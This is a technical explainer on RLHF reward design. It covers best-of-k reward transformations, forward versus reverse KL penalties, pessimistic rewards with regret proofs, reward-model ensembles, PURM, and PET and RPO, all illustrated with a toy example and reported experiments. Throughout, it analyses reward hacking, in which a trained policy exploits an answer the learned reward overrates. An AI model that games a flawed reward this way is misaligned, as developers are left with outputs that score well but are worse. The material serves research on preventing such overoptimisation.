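The proof computes how fast the average maximum rises as the policy gives answer y slightly more probability. Any of the k draws could be y, so the rate is k times the average of max(r(y), M), where M is the highest reward among the other k − 1 draws. This maximum equals M plus any amount by which r(y) exceeds M. The average of M is the same for every y, so it does not affect the optimum. The average excess is the integral of P(M ≤ u) over u up to r(y), and P(M ≤ u) = F(u)^(k−1) because all k − 1 draws must have rewards of at most u. The objective is strictly concave, so a policy that satisfies the resulting first-order condition is the only optimum.

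The slope of S at r is k·F(r)^(k−1). An improvement is therefore worth little at rewards that the other draws will probably beat.

A developer can calculate F before training, even though F is defined by the policy that training is supposed to find. The developer first sorts the possible rewards from lowest to highest. S is zero at the lowest reward, and each later value of S depends only on the probabilities of lower rewards. Given a guess for the constant c = 1/Z, the developer can therefore calculate each response's probability in turn as c·π_ref(y)·exp(S(r(y))/β). The sum of these probabilities increases with c, so only one value of c makes it equal 1.

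In the four-answer example with k = 2 and β = 1, guessing c = 0.3 gives a total of 0.58 and c = 0.4 gives 2.45. The correct value is about 0.347, which gives A, B, C and D transformed rewards of 0, 0.35, 0.99 and 4.97.

| k | Probability of D in one answer | Probability that the best of k is D | The same, after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
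| 4 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Training for larger k makes D less common in single answers, because a second D in the same batch adds nothing to the maximum. But the learned reward still ranks D first, so D wins most batches.

For a language model, the developer has to estimate the whole distribution of rewards for each prompt from sampled reference answers. The calculation is easier if quantiles replace the original rewards. If G(u) is the share of the optimal policy's answers with quantiles up to u, then, for continuous rewards, G satisfies

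G′(u) = C + G(u)^k/β, with G(0) = 0 and G(1) = 1,

and the transformed reward is β·log(C + G(q(y))^k/β). The constant C and the function G depend only on k and β, so one calculation serves every prompt.

When a program marks each answer right or wrong, S multiplies the reward by k·(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. With k = 4, the multiplier is about 2.9 if p is 0.1 and 0.004 if p is 0.9, so training concentrates on hard prompts. A single equation relates p to the reference policy's success rate, so developers can calculate the multiplier before training.

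Matrenok and colleagues trained 4- and 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and tested them on AIME 2026, a harder competition. Training with k = 1 usually helped most when the model had few attempts, while training with larger k did better when it had many. The 4-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern on programming problems, where the reward was the fraction of tests passed. On a validation set of mathematics problems, one version of the method generated one new answer per prompt at each step and matched an existing algorithm that needs at least k. The programming experiments used only the quantile version, and the formula was approximate there because test scores often tie. A program supplied the reward in both domains, so these experiments do not show how the method behaves when a learned reward is wrong.

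### Reversing the KL penalty

A transformed reward can also reproduce the effect of a different penalty. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), averages log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) over the reference policy's answers, so it mainly penalises the policy for giving low probability to answers that the reference policy gives. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) includes a reward transformation that gives reverse-KL and forward-KL training the same optimum.

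One such transformation follows from setting the derivative of E_π[r] − β·KL(π_ref‖π) to zero, which gives

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)).

The constant λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Reverse-KL training on the reward −β·log(λ − r(y)) has the same optimum, as substituting that reward into the usual formula confirms.

In the example, at β = 1, λ is about 6.012 and the transformed rewards of A, B, C and D are −1.79, −1.61, −1.39 and 4.39. D's lead over C grows from 4 points to 5.8, and D's probability rises from 60% to 81%. The forward penalty increases when the policy gives A, B and C too rarely, but it does not directly penalise giving D too often.

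The equivalence concerns exact optima, so training runs can still differ. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine, and its average accuracy was 42.3% with a forward KL penalty and 36.4% with a reverse KL penalty. However, they applied the penalty to each token, measured it relative to a moving average of the policy's own weights, and halved the learning rate for forward KL. When they added a term that spread probability away from the most likely tokens, reverse KL reached 42.5%.

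### Optimal for a wrong reward

All these theorems hold whether or not the reward is accurate. In the toy problem from *InfAlign*, training on quantiles at β = 0.1 with no inference procedure produces a policy that beats the reference policy 90% of the time according to the learned reward, whichever reward model the developer uses. The policy is always optimal for its stated goal, but its true win rate is 90% if the learned reward ranks answers correctly, 50% if it ranks them at random, and 10% if it ranks them in reverse.

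A transformation that is better for that goal can even make the true result worse. The table compares policies for the four-answer example when the developer uses best-of-4. Both trained policies have a KL divergence of about 0.88 from the reference policy.

| Policy | Probability of D in one answer | Best-of-4 win rate under the learned reward | Average true reward with best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
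| Reference policy | 0.01 | 50% | 1.33 |
| Trained on the quantile q | 0.07 | 76% | 0.72 |
| Trained on e^(10q) | 0.28 | 89% | −1.64 |

The exponential suits best-of-4 because it strongly favours the highest-ranked answers, and here the highest-ranked answer is D.

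## How does lowering uncertain rewards give a guarantee?

Pessimism lowers an answer's score more when the comparisons provide less information about it. Unlike squashing, it can therefore treat D differently from a reliable answer that also scores 6. Its regret guarantee holds only if the developer's uncertainty estimates are large enough, which is hard to ensure in practice.

### The proof

Let r̂ be the learned reward and r* the true reward. Suppose the developer knows a limit Γ(y) on the error for every answer, so that

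|r*(y) − r̂(y)| ≤ Γ(y).

Comparisons do not fix the zero point of a prompt's scores, so this only needs to hold after adding some constant to all of them. The developer trains on r̂ − Γ, the lowest value that the true reward could have. Call the resulting policy π̂ and choose any comparison policy π_c. The regret of π̂ against π_c is the sum of three differences:

E_πc[r*] − E_π̂[r*] = (E_πc[r*] − E_πc[r̂ − Γ]) + (E_πc[r̂ − Γ] − E_π̂[r̂ − Γ]) + (E_π̂[r̂ − Γ] − E_π̂[r*]).

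The first difference is at most 2·E_πc[Γ], because r* can exceed r̂ by Γ and the developer has subtracted another Γ. The second is at most zero because π̂ maximises the average of r̂ − Γ. The third is at most zero because r̂ − Γ never exceeds r*. Therefore

regret ≤ 2·E_πc[Γ].

With a KL penalty, the same steps give a bound of 2·E_πc[Γ] on the shortfall in KL-penalised true reward. The shortfall in true reward alone can exceed this bound by up to β·KL(π_c‖π_ref).

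The bound averages Γ only over answers from the comparison policy π_c. Γ must be large enough on every answer the trained policy might give, but it needs to be small only on the answers π_c gives, so the preference comparisons need to cover only those answers.

In the four-answer example, suppose Γ is 0.5 for A, B and C and 9 for D. The developer trains on scores of −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and −3. At β = 1, the policy gives D about 3 times in 10,000 and earns an average true reward of 1.33. If π_c is the policy trained on the true reward, the bound on the KL-penalised shortfall is about 1.00, of which D contributes 0.003. If the developer knew so little about D that its Γ had to be 100, the bound would increase by only 0.03.

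Without the subtraction, a similar argument gives a bound of E_πc[Γ] + E_π̂[Γ]. The second term averages over the trained policy's answers, and training moves the policy toward overrated answers. In the example, the trained policy gives D 60% of the time, and the bound rises to about 6.1.

### Finding the error limit from comparisons

The proof assumes that the developer already has Γ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show how to calculate the uncertainty from the comparisons when the true reward is linear:

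r*(y) = θ*·φ(y).

Here φ(y) is a known list of d features, such as the output of a pretrained language model without its final layer, and θ* is an unknown list of weights. For each comparison, x is the difference between the two answers' features, and the matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the n comparisons. Σ is large in directions in which the compared answers often differed.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

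‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ f, where f = C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

The distance ‖u‖_M is √(uᵀMu), so errors count for more in directions with more data. B limits the size of θ*, C is a constant, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The factor γ is small when rewards can differ greatly, because an annotator who nearly always prefers one answer reveals little about the size of the gap. If rewards can differ by up to 5 points, 1/γ is about 150, so the constants in the bound can be large.

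All the weights θ within distance f of θ̂ form a confidence set. Pessimistic maximum likelihood scores each policy by its worst average reward over this set, which equals the policy's average estimated reward minus

f·‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)·(E_π[φ] − v)‖.

The estimate and the penalty are both measured relative to a reference feature vector v, because comparisons give information only about differences between answers. If two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them reveals nothing about the weight on the first feature. Without subtracting v, the penalty could be arbitrarily large even though the developer knows which answer is better. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

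The three-part proof then bounds the policy's regret by a constant times f times the length of (Σ + λI)^(−1/2)·(E_πc[φ] − v). If the data cover π_c well and λ is chosen suitably, this bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Zhu and colleagues also prove that, up to constant factors, no method can do better on every problem with the same coverage.

This penalty depends on a policy's average features rather than on each answer separately, so uncertainties about different answers can partly cancel. A developer can instead calculate a penalty for each answer and subtract it from that answer's reward. The same proof applies, but the bound can be larger because the average length of several vectors is at least the length of their average.

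### A case where more data does not help maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four answers and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9, in which ordinary maximum likelihood fails for any number of comparisons.

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| y₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| y₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| y₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Annotators compare y₁ with y₂ in all but one of the n comparisons, and y₂ with y₃ in the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, y₂ wins that single comparison 27% of the time, although it is worse. Maximum likelihood then gives the first feature a positive weight, which puts y₁ ahead of y₄ and y₂ ahead of y₃. A policy that picks the highest score therefore chooses y₁ or y₂ and loses at least 1 point compared with y₄. Its expected regret is at least 0.27 however large n becomes, since the additional comparisons reveal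 nothing about the first feature. (The theorem states a weaker limit of 0.1.)

Pessimistic maximum likelihood keeps a large penalty on y₁ and y₂, because only one comparison gives information about their shared feature. If v is set to the features of y₃, the penalty on y₄ shrinks as n grows. No annotator has judged y₄, but its advantage over y₃ equals the advantage of y₁ over y₂, which n − 1 comparisons measure.

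Coverage therefore depends on an answer's features, so an answer can be well covered without appearing in the data. This inference depends on the linear model being right. For rewards that are not linear in their weights, the paper's error bound includes a term that does not shrink to zero as data accumulate. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may be unable to apply the algorithm directly to a neural network.

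### Turning uncertainty into one effective reward

For neural networks, developers usually estimate a range of plausible rewards for each answer and reduce it to one number. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive this number, the effective reward, from a worst-case argument. Let p be the estimated probability distribution of an answer's reward. An imagined adversary may replace p with any distribution Q, but pays a cost of β·KL(Q‖p). The effective reward is the lowest value that the adversary can achieve:

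r̃(y) = min over Q of E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p).

The solution uses the same step as the derivation of the KL-penalised policy. Define Q_opt(r) as proportional to p(r)·exp(−r/β). Substituting this into the expression gives

E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) = β·KL(Q‖Q_opt) − β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The last term does not depend on Q, and the KL term is zero when Q = Q_opt. The effective reward is therefore

r̃(y) = −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

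If p is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E_p[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and so

r̃(y) = μ − σ²/(2β).

For other distributions, this is the start of a longer series whose later terms depend on features such as skew.

The adversary's β need not equal the β used to penalise the policy. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity, which leaves developers with one fewer parameter to tune but makes the uncertainty penalty very large when β is small. At β = 0.005, the value in the main PAR experiments, a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower an answer's reward by 25 points.

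### Ensembles as special cases

A common way to estimate p is to train several reward models and treat their scores as equally likely. Hahami and colleagues trace three rules for combining these scores to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), in which Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that cautious rules reduced reward hacking. All three rules are related through the effective reward.

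- **Mean.** As β grows, changing p becomes too expensive for the adversary, and the effective reward approaches the average score.
- **Worst case.** As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, so the effective reward approaches the minimum.
- **Variance penalty.** This rule subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. It matches the effective reward for a Gaussian p if λ = 1/(2β), and otherwise leaves out the later terms of the series.

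Suppose D is bad, but eight of ten reward models give it a score of 6 and the other two give it −3. The mean is 4.2.

| β | Effective reward of D | Mean minus sample variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 3.48 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 2.40 |
| 1 | −1.39 | −3.00 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | −10.20 |

The two rules nearly agree at large β. At β = 0.5, the variance penalty puts D far below the lowest score any model gave it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the later terms are hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models and Gaussian scores.

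The worst-case rule also requires the models' scores to have a common zero point. If one model scored every answer 10 points lower than the others, its score would usually be the minimum, and the ensemble would behave like that single model.

### Can uncertainty be a reason to raise a reward?

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic effective reward. They start from the Bayesian reading of RLHF, which treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is good, once the highest possible reward is set to zero. Averaging this probability over p gives

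r̃(y) = β·log E_p[exp(r/β)],

which is μ + σ²/(2β) for a Gaussian. The bonus arises because the exponential gives more weight to the chance that the answer is excellent than to the chance that it is terrible.

Optimism makes sense when the developer will collect more comparisons, because a policy that tries uncertain answers produces examples for annotators to judge. For the same reason, Zhu and colleagues propose asking annotators about pairs whose feature difference is least well covered by the existing data. Without new comparisons, nothing corrects a mistaken bonus. With μ = 6 and σ = 3 for D and σ = 0.5 elsewhere, optimistic training at β = 1 produces a policy that gives D 99% of the time.

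Ignoring the uncertainty would be best if p correctly described what the developer knows and the developer cared only about the expected true reward minus the KL penalty. The expected reward of a policy is the average of the mean reward μ over its answers, so the best effective reward would then be μ. Pessimism may give up some expected reward to protect against an unlucky outcome or an error in p. This protection is valuable if the policy can find answers where p is badly wrong.

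### How large must the uncertainty be?

The next table applies μ − σ²/(2β) to the four answers, using the learned rewards as the means. A, B and C have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| β | Average true reward, no penalty | With σ = 3 on D | With σ = 1 on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.26 | 1.25 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | −2.96 | 1.75 | −2.83 |
| 0.1 | −3.00 | 2.00 | 0.05 |

At β = 1, a standard deviation of 3 lowers D's score from 6 to 1.5. D then ranks below C, and the policy gives it about 2% of the time. A standard deviation of 1 lowers D's score only to 5.5, so the policy still gives it half the time. In both cases the reward model's score for D is less reliable than its scores for the other answers, but in the second case the standard deviation understates this unreliability, so the penalty helps little.

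Even the successful penalty does not satisfy the regret proof's condition. It subtracts 4.5 points from D, whose reward is overestimated by 9, so D's effective reward is still above its true reward. The policy does well because D is rare under the reference policy and no longer has the highest score. To satisfy the condition, the developer would have to subtract at least three standard deviations when σ = 3, and at least nine when σ = 1.

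Lowering β helps in the last column because it also raises the penalty on D, from 0.5 points at β = 1 to 5 points at β = 0.1. The same change would push an excellent answer with σ = 1 below a mediocre answer whose score the models agree on.

### Models that are wrong together

An ensemble's variance measures disagreement, so it cannot reveal an error that every member makes. If all ten models score D at 6, the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalised score are all 6. The subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". According to Hahami and colleagues, the paper found that members can share failures, and that the worst-case rule can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

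In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) found that ten independently trained scoring layers disagreed on four sets of test prompts. On each set, the median variance of the score for an accepted answer was above 3, which at β = 1 would mean a penalty of more than 1.5 points. The difference between the scores of accepted and rejected answers also varied, so the layers did not merely have different zero points. But all ten layers used the output of the same frozen network. If that network represents a bad answer and a good one in nearly the same way, no layer can easily separate them.

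*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an ensemble of five separately trained reward models on ordinary chat and on unfamiliar data (mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text). The models disagreed by similar amounts on all of them, so a penalty based on that disagreement would not have discouraged a policy from moving into the unfamiliar areas.

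### Learning the uncertainty from the comparisons

Sun and colleagues instead train one reward model, PURM, to output both a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. The difference in reward between two answers is then Gaussian, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². The predicted probability that the first answer is preferred is the average of the sigmoid over this distribution. PURM learns both outputs by maximum likelihood from ordinary comparisons.

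Because of the sigmoid's shape, a smaller standard deviation σ raises the likelihood when the mean difference correctly predicts the annotator's choice, and a larger σ raises it when the prediction is wrong. σ therefore responds to conflicting labels, but nothing in this objective directly raises it for a kind of answer that is missing from the data.

PURM bases its penalty on how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent answers, rather than on σ itself. It measures overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely overlap. It then subtracts 10 times the average overlap from the mean reward.

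Overlap is a questionable measure of ignorance, because an answer with an unusually high score overlaps little with the rest. In the four-answer example, with σ = 3 on D and 0.5 elsewhere, the average overlap with the reference policy's answers is 0.71 for A, 0.72 for B, 0.44 for C and 0.27 for D, so the penalty would increase D's lead. Once the policy gives D 60% of the time, D mostly overlaps with earlier copies of itself, and its average rises to 0.73, above 0.51 for C. The penalty then reduces D's lead over C, but it would also count against a good answer that had become common.

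PURM nevertheless performed well in training. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the policy's answers against GPT-4o's.

| Reward | Training step with the highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
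| Ensemble, worst case | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline by about 250 steps but barely changed the best result. PURM did better on both measures. Replacing the overlap with σ gave worse results, and a penalty five times larger stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy. Each entry is a single figure with no measure of variation between runs, so differences of one or two points among the ensembles may mean little.

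### Restricting movement toward uncertain answers

Banerjee and Gopalan leave the reward unchanged and instead use the variance to penalise the policy more for changing the probability of an answer with an uncertain score. They prove that such a policy is no more likely to fall below the reference policy's true reward than one with an ordinary limit on how far it can move from the reference. The proof assumes that each learned score equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise with mean zero, so the guarantee covers random errors but not a shared tendency to overrate D.

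They also give a formula for the best policy when the KL penalty on each answer is proportional to its variance:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/(βσ²(y))).

The stated formula is correct only if every answer has the same variance. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives an exponent of (r̂(y) − c)/(βσ²(y)) − 1, where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Dropping c makes the result depend on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. With σ = 3 on D, σ = 0.5 elsewhere and β = 1, the formula almost never gives D. If every score were 10 points lower, it would almost always give D, although the best policy would be the same.

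In the experiment, GPT-2 continued film reviews by up to ten tokens. Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 policies with the variance-weighted penalty and compared them with policies from ordinary PPO, tuning the penalties to give equal KL divergence. They scored the results with an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

| Policies | Mean score | Variance of the policies' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.19 | 0.002 |
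| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Variance-weighted penalty | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The variance-weighted policies were more consistent but improved much less. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 39% of the variance-weighted policies scored below the reference mean, compared with about 27% of the ordinary policies. By this estimate, variance weighting was more likely than the ordinary method to produce a policy worse than the reference, contrary to the theorem's prediction.

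### Lower bounds for best-of-n

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use the linear model again to calculate a confidence interval for each answer's reward. Their model allows some annotators to be more reliable than others, and the intervals include the uncertainty about that reliability. Pessimistic best-of-n then returns the answer whose interval has the highest lower bound. They prove that its regret against the best candidate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, and that the comparisons need to cover only the best answers well.

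The width of the intervals depends on how many answers they must cover at once. A 95% interval for one answer extends about 2 standard errors to each side. For 128 candidates, extending each interval to about 3.5 standard errors is enough for all of them to hold at once at least 95% of the time. The theorem instead uses a region that must contain all the reward weights together. With the 2,048 weights in the experiment, this requires about 45 standard errors, so a developer who uses ordinary 95% intervals does not get the theorem's guarantee.

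Liu and colleagues fitted the model to about 34,000 comparisons, then drew up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model. A separate reward model scored the chosen answers. They tested four versions of best-of-n, each with five different numbers of candidates, and the pessimistic choice scored higher in 17 of the 20 cases. For the basic version, the gains ranged from 0.7% to 2.2%.

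The basic version's score fell by about 17%, both with and without pessimism, as the number of candidates rose from 40 to 128. The intervals measure only the error from having a limited number of comparisons. If the features cannot express what people prefer, more comparisons narrow the intervals but do not make the reward correct.

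## Can the reward model be retrained so that it is safe to maximise?

The pessimistic methods described so far subtract a penalty from the learned reward model's scores, so they fail when the uncertainty estimate misses an error. Another approach is to retrain the reward model to give the lowest scores that still fit the comparisons. If this worked perfectly, a developer could train a policy to maximise those scores without a KL penalty.

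### Training the reward model against best-of-n

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposed pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET). The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons as usual, fine-tunes it with PET to make it cautious, and then trains the policy on the result.

The middle step is a game between a policy π and a reward r:

min over r, max over π: E_π[r] − E_ref[r] + w·L(r).

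Here L(r) is the reward model's ordinary training loss on the comparisons. The policy is trained to produce answers with high scores. The reward model is trained to lower those scores, but doing so raises L(r) if the model stops predicting the annotators' choices. Subtracting the reference policy's average score, E_ref[r], removes the reward's arbitrary zero point. The weight w is the β of the PET paper and is unrelated to the KL coefficient. A smaller w gives a more cautious reward.

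Games like this are hard to train because each side keeps changing in response to the other. Xu and colleagues simplify the game by allowing only best-of-n policies that draw from the same base policy but may select with different reward models. They prove that, among these policies, the one that selects with r itself has the highest average r (Proposition 2.1). Given the same n answers, this policy picks the one with the highest r, so no other selection rule can do better. The inner maximisation therefore has a known solution, and only the minimisation over r remains.

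Each training step of PET has four parts.

1. For each prompt in a batch, draw n answers from the base policy and pick the one with the highest current score.
2. Draw one answer from the reference policy.
3. Compute the picked answer's score minus the reference answer's score, plus w times the prediction loss on a batch of comparisons.
4. Adjust the reward model's parameters to reduce this total.

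The gradient needs no term for changes in the picked answer, because a tiny change in the scores doesn't affect which answer is picked from a batch unless two answers tie.

In the four-answer example with no comparisons that involve D, about 47% of batches contain a D when n = 64, and D's starting score of 6 is the highest in those batches. No comparisons counteract the lowering of D's score, so it falls until it equals C's. Below that level, D no longer has the highest score, and the 1% of reference answers that are D push its score slightly up again. PET therefore removes D's lead but leaves it tied with C. A KL-penalised policy would give C and D in a ratio of 19 to 1, but a policy that only maximises the score could choose either. Xu and colleagues draw reference answers at a low temperature, which makes rare answers rarer, so the upward push would be weaker in their experiments.

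PET also lowers the scores of good answers. Once D's score has fallen, C has the highest score in nearly every batch, and only the comparisons keep its score from falling too. If those comparisons are accurate and their pairs come from the reference policy, C's lead over B shrinks from 1 point to about 0.9 at w = 100 and to about 0.14 at w = 10. The experiments used w = 10, but training was a single pass through the data at a very small learning rate and may have stopped well short of the minimum.

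### What the PET theorem covers

Theorem 3.3 bounds regret in true reward. Let π̂ be the best-of-n policy that selects with the retrained reward r̂, and let the comparison policy be any other best-of-n policy with the same n and base policy. With N comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ (1 + e^R)²·(C² + 1)·√(6·log(M/δ)) / (4√N).

All rewards lie between −R and R, and M is roughly the number of distinguishable reward models that the network could represent. C measures coverage. Each possible reward model has an average error on the reward gap between the comparison policy's answers and the reference policy's answers, and a root-mean-square error on the reward gaps between compared answers in the data. C is the largest ratio of the first error to the second across all these models, so it is small when any reward model that is wrong about the comparison policy would also be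 visibly wrong on the data.

The theorem assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the true reward exactly, and that training finds the exact minimum. It also sets w in proportion to √N, so the reward becomes less conservative as data accumulate. The constants in the bound are large. With R = 3, C = 1, 100,000 comparisons and log(M/δ) = 100, a very low value for a neural network, the bound is about 17 points, although no policy can have regret above 6.

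The proof splits the regret into three differences, as in the general argument for pessimism. One step assumes that r̂ is the worst case for π̂, meaning that no other reward would give π̂ a lower objective value. The minimisation does not guarantee this, because it only finds the reward whose maximum objective value is lowest. A policy that attains this maximum need not be safe under other rewards. In rock-paper-scissors, every move is a best reply to an opponent who plays at random, but a player who always plays rock is easy to beat.

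The step would be valid if swapping the order of the minimum and maximum left the solution unchanged. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), whose proof the PET paper follows, uses a KL penalty to justify the swap for a similar game. PET drops the penalty, and the PET paper does not prove that the swap is still valid without it.

### PET in experiments

Xu and colleagues mainly tested PET on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They used Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, for both the policies and the reward models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged whether each policy's summary was better than the human one. The next table gives the win rates for best-of-n.

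| Reward | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| PET | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

At n = 64, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. Results with the ordinary reward did not decline as n grew, so best-of-n had not reached overoptimisation. PET's advantage must therefore come at least partly from ranking ordinary answers better. The advantage was smallest at n = 128, where overoptimisation would have been most likely.

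PPO gave a clearer test, because the ordinary reward failed badly without a KL penalty.

| Reward | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

PET prevented the collapse, and adding a KL penalty made its result worse. Its best policy was 0.6 points ahead of ordinary PPO with a penalty, and over two runs PET averaged 41.4% and PPO 40.5%. The stronger evidence of an improvement is that the judge chose PET's summaries 57.2% of the time when it compared the two policies directly.

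Xu and colleagues also compared PET with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two DPO variants designed to resist overoptimisation, RPO and χPO. In a second task, the policies continued film reviews from the IMDB dataset, and the score was the probability that a continuation was positive. The model that computed this score had also labelled the comparisons, so the score was the true reward for this task.

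| Method | Win rate against human summaries | Positive film reviews | PET's win rate against the method on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 25.6% | 89.6% | 72.0% |
| Best-of-n, ordinary reward | 32.0% | 90.7% | 61.6% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.2% | 91.8% | 57.2% |
| DPO | 38.8% | 95.0% | 50.1% |
| RPO | 34.0% | 93.5% | 58.4% |
| χPO | 39.2% | 92.8% | 52.8% |
| PET, PPO without KL penalty | 40.8% | 98.3% | – |

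In the direct comparison, PET and DPO scored about the same on summaries. On film reviews, PET's lead depends on the run. Its average over two runs was 96.1%, so the second run must have scored about 93.9%, below DPO's 95.0%. The film-review score also measures only sentiment, so a policy that wrote repetitive praise could score well.

### Does PET make the KL penalty unnecessary?

A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, has the subtitle "KL Regularization is Not Necessary". It adds that the ordinary reward model favoured long answers and that PET mostly removed this bias. The PPO results show that a policy can move far from the reference and still write good summaries, but not that a developer can safely leave out the KL penalty in general.

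One reason for doubt is that PET trains the reward model only against best-of-64. Best-of-64 can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of 64, so its KL divergence from the base policy is at most log 64, or about 4.2. The PPO policy without a penalty reached 114, far outside the set of policies that PET's training and theorem cover. If the base policy gives an overrated answer once in 10,000 samples, fewer than 1% of batches of 64 contain it, so PET rarely lowers its score. PPO can still find such an answer and make it common. The success in this test therefore depends on how the reward model generalised from the answers that PET did correct.

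The test was also small. Xu and colleagues trained policies with 1 billion parameters to write short texts, ran PPO for one epoch, and tried only one KL coefficient, 0.05. A longer run might have revealed more errors, and another coefficient might have improved ordinary PPO.

Experiments on larger models support the weaker claim that a KL penalty alone is often not enough to prevent reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter policy trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge showed similar reward hacking with no KL penalty and with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that gradient regularisation, which steers training toward policies for which the reward model is more accurate, works better than a KL penalty.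 Neither experiment tests a cautious reward model without any regularisation.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) comes closer. It describes policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters trained with reward models that had learned to resist adversarial inputs. A language-model judge preferred these policies to ones trained with ordinary reward models, and they stayed closer to the reference policy. The experiments kept the KL penalty, so they support making the reward model more robust but not removing the penalty.

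### Putting the cautious reward into the policy's loss

RPO (regularised preference optimisation), by Liu and colleagues, starts from nearly the same game as PET but keeps the KL penalty and allows any policy that gives only answers the reference policy could give:

max over π, min over r: η·(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r).

A larger η makes the reward more cautious. The baseline average, E_base[r], again removes the arbitrary zero point. The experiments use the preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline.

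If the minimum and maximum can swap places, the inner problem becomes the usual KL-penalised objective, whose highest value is β·log Z. This leaves η·(β·log Z − E_base[r]) + L(r) to minimise over r. The formula for the optimal policy gives r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting it cancels log Z, and after dropping a constant the loss is

ηβ·E_base[−log π(y)] + L(β·log(π/π_ref)).

The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers, and the second is the DPO loss. Adding supervised fine-tuning to DPO therefore has the same effect as training against a cautious reward.

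The fine-tuning term corrects a flaw in DPO. Liu and colleagues illustrate the flaw with three answers, a, b and c, and a single comparison in which a beats b. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so it is lowest whenever b has probability zero. A policy that gives a and c equally often therefore has the same loss as one that always gives a, even though c is the worst answer. The fine-tuning term is lowest when the policy always gives a.

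Like DPO, RPO gives developers no separate reward to inspect or modify before training the policy, whereas PET provides one. But RPO needs neither a separate reward model nor adversarial training.

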